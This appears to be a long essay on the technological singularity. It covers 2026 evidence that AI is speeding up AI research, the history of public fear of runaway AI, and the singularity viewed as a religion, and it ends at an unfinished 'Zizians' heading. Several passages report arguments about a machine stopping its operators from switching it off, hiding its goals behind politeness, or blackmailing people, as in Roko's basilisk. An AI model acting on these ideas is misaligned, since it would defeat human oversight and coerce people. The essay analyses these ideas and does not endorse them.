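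Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe models they built with seven other economists. They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only for feedback strong enough to cause an explosion. They ask instead whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", much the same condition as in the table. Of the links in the feedback loop, they are least sure how much an increase in capability speeds up the discovery of better algorithms.

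They also consider ways an acceleration might fizzle out, such as a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments, or AI getting better at research without getting better at much else. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming and can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. They describe their numerical estimates as a loose first draft.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, built a simpler model with eight parameters. According to the summary in METR's *Notes*, it predicts that AI will automate 99 per cent of AI research and development in about 2032. Kwa published the model in February 2026, before most of that year's measurements.

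### Is there one thing that explodes?

All of this treats capability as a single number that can double. Chalmers admits that his argument would almost certainly fail on some measures of intelligence, such as a logarithmic one, so he has to rely on measures that fit what people ordinarily mean by "far more intelligent".

Thorstad argues against an intelligence explosion by comparing growth in computing power with growth in performance. Over decades, the computing power behind programs for chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction has grown exponentially, while their performance has improved at best linearly. Between 1972 and 2022 the number of transistors in the best circuits grew 33-million-fold, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

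The chess example is ambiguous because the same games can show linear or exponential progress, depending on the measure. Players' strength is measured in Elo points, and every 400 points added to the gap between two players multiplies the stronger player's expected odds by ten. A straight line in Elo points is therefore an exponential in odds. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does for temperature. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. This is as much a problem for Thorstad's straight lines as for claims that progress has doubled in speed.

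Chalmers avoids the problem by replacing intelligence with any ability that improves itself, meaning that systems with more of it can build systems with proportionately more again. Programming might be one. Increases in that ability must also lead to increases in others that people care about, such as doing science or fighting wars. He thinks this is more plausible for science than for happiness. The link only has to hold in some kind of machine that people can build. This version is much harder to attack, but its prediction is narrower, because programming ability could grow explosively without any increase in wisdom.

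Another of Walsh's objections, which he considers one of the strongest, is that being able to do a task is different from being able to improve your ability to do tasks. By 2016 neural networks had become very good at recognising speech and images, but none had improved the learning algorithm behind it, which people had done slowly. People are also better at learning a particular skill than at learning how to learn.

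Walsh also asked why a runaway should begin at the human level. Chalmers had already allowed that it might begin lower, with a system less intelligent than people overall but good at improving itself. Walsh was right about the systems of 2016, but by 2026 this part of his case had held up worst, because AI systems had begun to do a good deal of the work of improving AI.

### Nordhaus's search in the economic statistics

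Before such evidence came from the laboratories, the Yale economist William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, looked for signs of a singularity in the whole economy. In a 2021 paper, "Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?", he asked whether growth was about to accelerate without limit because information technology could replace everything else, and worked out what the statistics should show if it were.

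As computing gets cheaper, buyers should spend a growing share of their money on it. Machines that replace workers should raise the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. The stock of capital should grow ever faster relative to output, and information equipment should make up a growing share of that capital. Productivity and wages should rise at an increasing rate.

Most of these tests failed, including the most direct one, since productivity was not accelerating. Two passed, because capital's share of income and information equipment's share of the capital stock had both risen. But they were rising so slowly that Nordhaus estimated they would take about a century to reach the critical levels.

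His figures come from before ChatGPT, so they show only that no economic singularity was under way in the decades before 2020. They could not have revealed a loop in its early stages inside a few companies. Thorstad distinguishes economic claims of this kind from the hypothesis he attacks, and thinks they deserve serious consideration.

### The measurements of 2026

The model's condition has two parts: how much each gain in AI speeds up research, and how much harder each gain makes the next one. Almost all the evidence from 2026 is about the first part.

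Anthropic reported that by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's systems, and that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The company warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain, because it measures only the quantity of code. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, estimated what the increase would mean if the new code were as good as the old. Allowing for the other parts of a researcher's job, he concluded that total output had probably more than doubled. Some of his colleagues disagree.

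Other tests in Anthropic's report are closer to research itself. The company regularly asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI. In May 2025 the best result was about three times the original speed, and by April 2026 it was about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach four times. In another experiment, a group of AI agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

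The company thinks its staff are still better than its models mainly at judging which problems matter and which results to believe. To test a small part of that judgement, it collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers, working with Claude, had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the person had made the better suggestion. The best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64 per cent. Because the person had gone wrong in every case, the scores show that the models improved but do not establish that their judgement is better than a researcher's. Choosing the next step in a session is also a much narrower task than deciding what a laboratory should work on for a year.

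Good choices matter to the loop because experiments use computing power. If the need for experiments holds back research, an AI that learns as much from fewer of them eases the limit that was supposed to stop the loop. In Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal*, Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power more efficiently than the best human experts, which is early evidence that this can happen.

Staff surveys give large numbers, but they are the weakest evidence. In March 2026, the median estimate from 130 Anthropic researchers was that AI multiplied their output by four. METR (2026) thought an earlier survey of the company's employees showed very little, partly because so few people had answered and partly because people are bad at judging how AI affects their productivity. For example, in an experiment METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster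 when it had slowed them down by 19 per cent.

### Two years of progress in one

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, is the most direct attempt to measure the loop. Its researchers spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data, including scores for unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they found that scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a statistical range of 1.5 to 2.8. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change.

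Allowing for more than statistical error, METR judges that progress was between 1.3 and 3 times as fast, a wider range, Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Its best guess is that AI's help accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, which means AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's researchers did not all agree, and Anthropic removed much of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent from the public version.

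Employees who used the best internal model told METR that they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. If everyone had worked twelve times as fast while progress went only 1.9 times as fast, the rule about bottlenecks implies that nearly half of the process had not sped up at all. Even infinitely fast staff could not then have pushed progress much past twice its old speed. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks, so it seems more likely that the employees overestimated their gains, or that too few staff were using the new model yet for it to affect the total.

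METR's separate work on task lengths shows a similar acceleration. The length of task that models can complete used to double every seven months, but by November 2026 it was doubling about every 3.6 months. A shrinking doubling time fits the top row of the table, but it also fits the early stages of the case with a bottleneck, and it can have causes outside any loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures but traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. People invented those models, and an invention can cause a one-time increase in the pace of progress.

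Task lengths are also an unreliable measure. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the margin of error for one model ran from 5 to 66 hours. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unlike real work because a computer has to be able to score them, they involve no other agents, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. He also thinks the human times come from a group that is too small and unrepresentative. METR has since moved to harder tasks, which answers some of these objections but not all.

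A more serious challenge comes from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam found that the real tasks AI finished reliably there were much shorter than the benchmarks suggest. At OpenAI, the length of task that models completed 80 per cent of the time also grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. If he is right, the benchmarks exaggerate how much research AI can take over, and therefore how strong the feedback loop would be.

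OpenAI's researchers now use AI heavily. The median researcher's AI spending rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to around $600 a day in late August, according to a company chart that Willison (2026) describes. The company hopes that by March 2028 it will have a model that can advance research on its own.

Forecasters drew different conclusions from the METR report. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He was surprised that others were surprised, including the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

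By the end of 2026, AI was clearly speeding up the research that produces AI, so a loop exists in that weak sense. Walsh had seen no sign of this ten years earlier. One doubling of the pace doesn't show whether it will lead to another, because nobody outside the laboratories knows how quickly the remaining improvements are getting harder to find. Human researchers also still decided what to work on, whereas in the table's model they have dropped out of the process.

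Whitfill and Cunningham have published a wish list of data that companies could release to narrow this down. Anthropic has been reluctant to publish some of it. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that a full account of what drives the speed-up would risk showing others how to go faster.

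## How fear of runaway AI reached the public, 2000 to 2026

Two years after the Extropians' exchange, *Wired*, a magazine that usually celebrated technology, published a frightening version of Kurzweil's future for a much larger audience. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. Bill Joy was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems and a co-author of the Java programming language, so readers had little reason to think he was hostile to computers.

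Joy's worry began in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998. He was sitting with the philosopher John Searle after a conference when Kurzweil joined them and said that progress would keep speeding up and that people would become robots or merge with them. Searle replied that robots couldn't be conscious. Joy had always thought of such machines as science fiction, and it disturbed him to hear an inventor he respected call them a near-term possibility. Kurzweil gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which Joy thought understated the dangers.

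One passage that Kurzweil quoted in the book troubled him most. It describes two possible outcomes if machines could do everything better than people. In the first, people would let machines make more and more of the decisions because the results were better. Nobody would deliberately hand over power, and the machines wouldn't seize it, but society would eventually become too complicated for people to run, and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". In the second, a tiny elite would keep control of the machines and no longer need anyone else's work. It might exterminate everybody else if it was ruthless, or look after them if it was kind, though they would be no freer than domestic animals.

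Readers of Kurzweil's book learned only after turning the page that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, had written the passage. His bombs killed three people and wounded many others over 17 years, and one badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and "criminally insane", but he saw some merit in the reasoning. He began giving friends the passage to read and watching their reaction when they learned who wrote it.

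Kaczynski said that nobody could guess how machines in full control would behave, which is close to Vinge's prediction horizon. But his passage doesn't describe an intelligence explosion. The danger in it comes from people slowly coming to depend on machines, or from other people.

Joy did not use the word "singularity" in his own argument, but he took the idea of accelerating change from Kurzweil. He expected computers to be a million times more powerful by 2030, which might be enough for an intelligent robot, and he thought robots that copy themselves would be a small step further. The copying frightened him more than the intelligence. A robot, engineered germ or microscopic machine that reproduces could spread from a single accident, whereas a bomb goes off only once. He also thought these technologies would require only knowledge, while nuclear weapons require rare materials and large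 facilities.

He saw only one realistic answer, "relinquishment", which meant limiting research into the most dangerous technologies. He pointed out that the United States had given up biological weapons without waiting for other countries, and that treaties against biological and chemical weapons followed. He admitted that companies would be much harder to check on than weapons laboratories. He also wanted scientists to adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke it.

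### The replies to Joy

Danny Hillis, a computer designer whom Joy consulted before writing the essay, told him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Kurzweil opposed relinquishment, including in his public debates with Joy. The fullest early reply came within weeks from two researchers connected with Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) said that Joy foresaw the technology but none of the social forces that would slow it. Futurists in the 1950s had predicted a small nuclear power plant in every home, but protesters, regulators, treaties and worried neighbours slowed the industry to a crawl. Consumer boycotts had just begun to do the same to genetically modified food.

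They also thought futurists tended to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", treating every step after the first as trivial.

The nuclear example supports Brown and Duguid less well than it seems to, because Joy's comparison was with the arms race. Public resistance held back power stations, but over the same decades the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of warheads. Brown and Duguid's technical judgement has held up worse. They wrote that computer science was about as far as it had ever been from a machine with the language, learning ability and common sense of a five-year-old. Joy's guess of 2030 for intelligent machines now looks much more accurate.

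Eden has a more practical objection to relinquishment. A ban would probably drive the research underground, into private laboratories that nobody monitors.

### What film changed

In October 2000 a local newspaper in New Jersey explained Joy's essay to its readers under the heading "Star Trek or Terminator?" (Dixon 2000, *Manifest Technology*). *The Terminator* was then sixteen years old. Most people already had a picture of a machine takeover before they heard any argument that one might happen, and the picture differs from the argument in several ways.

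The main difference is motive. Eden complains that machines in films hate people, while the machines that worry researchers are indifferent to them, like the hunters who wiped out the sea mink without meaning to.

Films also show the danger in a physical form, such as robots with guns, that people can see and shoot at. The human resistance usually has a chance of winning, but a machine far more intelligent than people would have little reason to start a fight it might lose.

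Eden draws the line between film and research a little too sharply, though. In *Terminator 2* (1991), the military system Skynet learns at a "geometric rate" and becomes self-aware. Its operators panic and try to switch it off, and it responds by starting a nuclear war. Without the self-awareness, this resembles researchers' argument that a machine with almost any aim has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the aim once it is off. A machine acting for that reason could look much like one rebelling against its operators.

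The confusion over motive still matters in practice, because someone who thinks the danger is hatred will feel safe with a machine that is polite and shows no resentment. According to the argument made in AI risk research, politeness is very weak evidence of a machine's goals.

Words with two meanings add to the confusion. Engineers call a car autonomous if it works without a driver, while philosophers use the word for someone who decides which rules to live by. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, thinks such double meanings contribute to both fears and hopes. A reader who hears that an army is buying autonomous weapons may well imagine weapons that make their own plans.

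A film can also get the argument right. Eden recommends the old story of the sorcerer's apprentice, which Disney filmed for *Fantasia*. The apprentice tells an enchanted broom to fetch water, and it floods the house because it keeps following that order.

### The warnings of 2014 to 2025

In May 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists published an article in the *Independent* that opened with *Transcendence*, a film then in cinemas, to get the public's attention. They said that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake in history". They described Good's self-improving machines and credited Vinge with calling the result a "singularity", by which they meant an intelligence explosion.

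That December Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", because it would redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate. He was describing the singularity without using the word. The entrepreneur Elon Musk had recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in August, adding that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he compared building it to "summoning the demon". Musk didn't mention a singularity either, and the image was closer to the films than to Bostrom's book.

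The press often illustrated such stories with Arnold Schwarzenegger's cyborg face, Eden recalls, and an American think tank called Hawking and Musk "fear-mongering luddites".

In 2015, Hawking and Musk both signed two open letters published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks. The January letter called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and did not use the word "singularity" or mention an intelligence explosion. The July letter opposed an arms race in weapons that choose their own targets. Its signers were worried about the people who would use such weapons. They warned that the weapons would need no rare materials, so terrorists and dictators would soon get them, much as Joy had argued about his three technologies.

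In a letter published in March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the same institute asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also asked whether people should let machines flood them with propaganda, whether they should automate away all the jobs, and whether they should develop minds that might eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Loss of control was one of several fears in the letter, which did not use the word "singularity".

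That May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a single 22-word sentence stating that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement does not mention the singularity or explain how extinction would happen, which probably helped it attract so many signatures. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, so people now heard the warning from the companies building the systems.

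The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 went further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Its supporters included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The statement names loss of control and extinction among its concerns, so it contains the idea of the singularity without using the word. Of all these warnings, only the May 2014 article used it.

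### What people tell pollsters

Pollsters have worded questions about losing control of AI very differently. In April 2023, days after the pause letter, YouGov bluntly asked a huge sample how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race (YouGov, 2023). It asked again that November (YouGov, 2023) and a year later, as MarketingProfs reports. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) describes a more softly worded YouGov survey of voters.

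The most recent American figures come from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and an Associated Press-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The Russian survey in the last row comes from Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) ("Most Russians call the threat of losing control of AI real").

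| Date | Pollster and sample | View | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | YouGov, 20,810 US adults | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| August 2023 | YouGov, US registered voters | AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race | 75% of Democrats, 78% of Republicans |
| November 2023 | YouGov, 1,989 US adults | Same question as in April | 43% |
| November to December 2024 | YouGov, 1,110 US adults | Same question | 36% |
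| September 2026 | Quinnipiac, US adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| October 2026 | AP-NORC, US adults | AI is developing "too fast" | 64% |
| November 2026 | Russian Field, 1,800 Russian adults | Fears that AI may escape human control are justified | 59% |

Much of the difference between the poll results comes from wording. In 2023, three-quarters of voters agreed that AI could someday be a threat, but fewer than half of adults said they were concerned that it would end the human race. People can accept that something is possible without worrying about it. Quinnipiac's 73 per cent doesn't mean that fear has risen by more than half since 2023, because its question asked about concern over something that AI "could potentially" do.

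Headlines tend to blur the distinction between believing AI is a risk and fearing it. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reported a Politico poll in which most people thought AI could destroy humanity. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) also presented this belief as fear, if it was describing the same poll, as the dates suggest. The Express Tribune was more careful in *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), reporting that about two-thirds saw a moderate risk.

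YouGov's repeated question is the best guide to change. Concern fell by ten points between April 2023 and the end of 2024, while AI was improving quickly, and rose again during 2025, according to YouGov. It also became partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent.

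Views on the speed of AI progress have been steadier. In February 2026, 63 per cent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026), almost the same share as AP-NORC found in October. AP-NORC also found that Americans under 30 were more concerned about the pace than those over 60. In Russia, by contrast, 68 per cent of people over 60 call the fear of losing control of AI justified, against 49 per cent of those under 30.

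### Which fear is commoner

More Americans worry about what people will do with AI than about what AI will do by itself. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September, found that majorities worried about both, but more worried about misuse by people.

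Worries about misinformation and privacy are the most widespread. A YouGov survey on technology in general found 84 per cent concerned about its effect on misinformation and 83 per cent about privacy, but only 41 per cent concerned that a technology would end the human race. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of over 4,400 adults in August 2025, described in Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI Than Excited*, 77 per cent feared that AI would be used to cause political chaos and 71 per cent that it would put too many people out of work permanently, while 67 per cent thought it would have consequences beyond human control. That last phrase could cover much more than a runaway machine.

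Spiegel argues that people overestimate the danger of an AI that wipes out humanity and underestimate the loss of privacy and the spread of faked videos. The polls don't fit this claim well, at least for Americans, who worry about privacy and false information more often than about extinction. The polls don't measure whether people worry enough about any of these dangers.

Fear of job losses has grown quickly. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 per cent in April 2025 to 70 per cent in March 2026. But many people expect the losses to affect other people. In the YouGov survey of late 2024, 72 per cent were not concerned about losing their own jobs or hours.

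The gap between control and jobs disappears when people are asked what the government should do. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

Chapman University's yearly survey of American fears shows how fear of AI compares with other fears. It polled 1,221 adults online in April 2026, according to Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* ("Artificial intelligence entered the ten greatest fears for the first time"). Corrupt officials ranked first, with 61.1 per cent afraid or very afraid, and a world war ranked second, at 58 per cent. AI harming the political process was third, at 51.9 per cent, and AI harming the economy was seventh, at 49.7 per cent. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans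 fear most* (2026) reports that both ranked above climate change and cyberterrorism.

AI's entry into the top ten fears made headlines, including Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* (2026), but it is weak evidence that fear of AI had risen. In the previous year's list, Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025), 49.2 per cent were afraid of AI replacing people at work. In 2026, almost the same share reported fear in response to a broader question about AI, which was enough for seventh place partly because some other fears had declined.

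Weekly users of AI are less likely to fear its effect on politics than people who never use it (46 per cent against 55). But in the late 2024 YouGov survey, people who said they knew a great deal about AI were more likely than average to be concerned about extinction (49 per cent against 36). These differences do not show that using AI or learning about it changes people's minds, since people who dislike it may avoid it in the first place.

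### Did the idea of a singularity cause the fear?

People in touch with the singularity movement made many of the early public warnings, or supplied the arguments for them. Kurzweil's ideas alarmed Joy, Musk had been reading Bostrom, and Hawking repeated Good's argument almost step by step. The movement's influence on these few people is well documented, but its influence on the wider public is much harder to establish.

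Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023 and has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since. The rise came when ChatGPT was new and the pause letter and the extinction statement were in the news, so the figures can't separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of the product. The question also covers every kind of concern about AI, not just fear of runaway AI.

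Feelings could still have changed while the results on that question stayed flat, because someone already more concerned than excited would give the same answer after becoming more concerned. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, a poll of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025, found 63 per cent extremely or very worried about AI, seven points more than two years earlier.

Surveys also cannot show whether public fear of runaway machines changed after Joy's essay or Kurzweil's books. According to Our World in Data, most surveys of opinion on AI are snapshots, and few pollsters have asked the same question for years.

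Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), analysed thirty years of *New York Times* articles. Coverage of AI was more optimistic than pessimistic throughout, but worries about losing control of it grew in the final years of the period, which fits the warnings of 2014 and 2015. The study covers only what one newspaper printed, which may differ from what readers believed.

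Experiments can show whether warnings cause fear. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran one mainly to test whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms, and they also found that reading about AI catastrophe made people more concerned about it. So warnings can raise fear, at least for as long as a survey lasts. But the experiment tested catastrophe stories in general. To isolate the effect of the singularity and see whether it lasts, researchers would have to give some readers a story about a self-improving machine and others an equally frightening story without one, then question both groups again months later.

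Two other facts count against the singularity as the main cause of this fear. People feared rebellious machines before the idea became popular. Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", already has robots exterminating humanity. The singularity also makes it hard to explain the split between liberals and conservatives since 2023, because both groups heard the idea. Politics is a likelier reason, since President Trump, a Republican, has opposed slowing AI down.

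Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* explains the fear of AI more broadly. It traces popular predictions that technology will destroy civilisation back to the First World War, and treats AI as the latest in a series that includes nuclear war, overpopulation and global warming. If that is right, people would have found something to fear even without Vinge or Kurzweil. This is an interpretation of history, though, and a habit of expecting disaster doesn't make any particular warning false. For example, the fear after 1918 that bombers would destroy cities came true in the Second World War.

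The evidence best supports the view that the idea of the singularity gave scientists and company leaders an argument for taking runaway machines seriously, and that their warnings gave an old fear new authority. Many people who now share the fear have probably never heard the argument. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks running day and night on Interstate 35. His example of machines that kill people was *Terminator*.

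## The singularity as a faith or an ideology

Critics have often called belief in a singularity a new religion. By the late 1990s, science-fiction readers were joking about a rapture for nerds. Fisher and Severini list six works, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, that make the charge seriously, mostly against Kurzweil.

### Apocalyptic AI

Robert Geraci, an American scholar of religion, made the most detailed comparison in his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He compared popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses such as the Book of Revelation. In the ancient texts, the present world is corrupt and believers feel like strangers in it. A break is certain to come soon, after which the faithful will receive new, purified bodies and live in a perfected world. Geraci found the same pattern in the AI books, except that Moravec and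 Kurzweil saw the corruption in biology and wanted to escape slow brains and death rather than a wicked empire.

Kurzweil's account fits the pattern well. His 2005 book calls the human body "version 1.0" and complains about how easily it fails. He expects the break in 2045, followed by better versions of the body. Intelligence would then spread from Earth until it "saturates" the universe, rearranging matter and energy to compute as well as possible. Fisher and Severini point out that he calls this spread of order the "purpose" of the technological change people experience. His account also includes something like a soul, because he thinks a person is a pattern that could continue in a different material. He has kept boxes of his dead father's papers for decades, and in his 2024 book he describes talking to a chatbot built from his father's writings. He answered "Not yet" when the maker of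 a documentary asked him whether God exists.

Fisher and Severini also mention a possible ancestor, the French Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who thought evolution was leading the universe towards a final unity of minds. The essayist Megan O'Gieblyn, who grew up as an evangelical Christian and read Kurzweil after losing her faith, has argued that there may be a direct historical link.

In other respects, Kurzweil's vision of the future does not fit the religious pattern well. It includes no judgment of the dead and no damnation. He attributes this future to a supposed law of technology, and anyone can check his forecasts against the price of computing. He says that being a singularitarian is a matter of understanding, not faith.

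The young Yudkowsky fits Geraci's pattern at least as well as Kurzweil does. In "Staring into the Singularity" he wrote that he had "had it" with dictatorships, torture chambers, old age and 150,000 deaths a day. His account of discovering Vinge sounds like a conversion story. He expected a sudden break, and for a time he thought the "Powers" would make him one of them.

The older Yudkowsky still expects the break but has given up nearly everything else in his earlier view. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) quotes him writing in 2023 that the most likely result of building a superhuman AI under anything like present conditions is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". Ancient apocalypses comforted persecuted people by promising that God would soon put things right, whereas Yudkowsky promises believers no salvation and wants governments to prevent the event.

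Jon Lindsay, who teaches security studies at Georgia Tech, compares Yudkowsky's worldwide moratorium to the *katechon*, which in Christian tradition holds back the end of the world. (The investor Peter Thiel reverses the comparison and warns that the regulators might be the Antichrist.) But if building the machine counts as welcoming a messiah and banning it counts as restraining the apocalypse, almost any view of a very powerful technology will resemble religion. A comparison with religion is more informative when it is specific, as Geraci's is.

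Besides stories about the end of the world, religions have rituals, communities and duties, and the evidence of a resemblance here is mixed. Since 2011, people in the rationalist community, which grew up around LessWrong and tries to reason more accurately, have celebrated the winter solstice with songs and speeches. Many effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money, pledge a tenth of their income to charity. The pledge resembles a tithe, though political parties also have songs and dues. The former Google engineer Anthony Levandowski founded a church to worship an AI, Way of the Future, and closed it after a few years.

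Beth Singler, a British anthropologist, uses the looser idea of implicit religion. The scholar Edward Bailey developed it to describe commitments that organise people's lives as a religion would, even if they consider themselves entirely secular. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018), Singler applies it to thought experiments about the singularity, especially Roko's Basilisk, which appeared on LessWrong.

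### Roko's basilisk

On 23 July 2010 Roko, the reader who had argued with Yudkowsky about optimisation, posted an argument about what a superintelligence might do to people who had failed to help create it. It goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that people eventually build a superintelligence that wants the best for humanity.
2. Every day without it costs lives, so it would want people in the past to have done all they could to bring it about sooner.
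3. It can't change the past. But people in the past can think about what it will do, and if they expect it to punish those who knew about it and didn't help, some of them will help.
4. It therefore has a reason to be the kind of machine that carries out such punishments, even though by then they achieve nothing.
5. If the guilty are dead, it can simulate exact copies of them and punish those.
6. The threat can't influence anyone who has never thought of it, so only people who know the argument are in danger.

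The last step gave the argument its name, after the basilisk, a mythical creature that kills anyone who looks at it. Roko presented the argument as a drawback of plans to build a benevolent AI, and he suggested a way out that involved risky bets rather than telling people to obey.

Step 4 comes from a puzzle called Newcomb's problem. An almost perfect predictor shows you an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box, and you can take both or only the closed one. It has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that you would leave the open one. The contents are already fixed when you choose, so taking both boxes always gets you $1,000 more. Yet people who take only the closed box nearly always leave with $1 million. Yudkowsky favoured decision theories that recommend taking only the closed box, because the predictor responds to the kind of chooser you are. In Roko's argument,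 the living person is the predictor, and the machine is the chooser whose later action has to match the prediction.

But people are very bad at predicting what a superintelligence will do. Punishing people decades later can't change what somebody imagined in 2010, so the machine loses nothing by not punishing anyone.

Even if the prediction worked, the threat would benefit the machine only against people who give in. Suppose a person's help is worth H to the machine and punishing someone uses resources worth c. The machine gains H if the person gives in, but loses c if the person refuses and it carries out the threat. If people are known to ignore blackmail consistently, the machine therefore has no reason to attempt it.

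Singler's title refers to Blaise Pascal, who argued in the seventeenth century that it is safer to believe in God, because belief requires little sacrifice and disbelief risks an infinite loss. The usual objection, that some other god might punish belief, applies equally well here, since a different machine might punish the people who helped to build its rival. A machine that wanted the best for humanity would also be unlikely to torture people, and you may not care what happens to a copy of yourself.

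In a 2016 survey of LessWrong readers and former readers, about seven in ten of those who answered the question said the argument was wrong, and about one in twenty accepted it outright. Around a fifth said it had made them anxious at some point, though more than half of these said they worried about everything.

Yudkowsky replied to the post within hours, partly in capital letters, telling Roko not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail people. He then deleted the post and banned the subject from the site for about five years. He later explained that he hadn't believed the argument. He was angry that someone would publish an idea they thought could harm readers, and he worried that somebody might find a version that worked.

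Without the ban, the argument would probably have remained one of many strange posts on a philosophical website. To outsiders, the deletion looked like proof that the site's founder was frightened. Critics reproduced the argument elsewhere, while its defenders and opponents on LessWrong could not discuss it. In July 2014 the writer David Auerbach called it "the most terrifying thought experiment of all time" in *Slate*. In 2018 gossip columns reported that Elon Musk and the singer Grimes had met through a pun on it.

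Singler argues convincingly that the story is religious in form. It contains an all-powerful judge, punishment after death and forbidden knowledge, all devised by people who considered themselves secular. But the story's fame is weak evidence of what singularitarians believe, because most of them never accepted it.

### The Zizians

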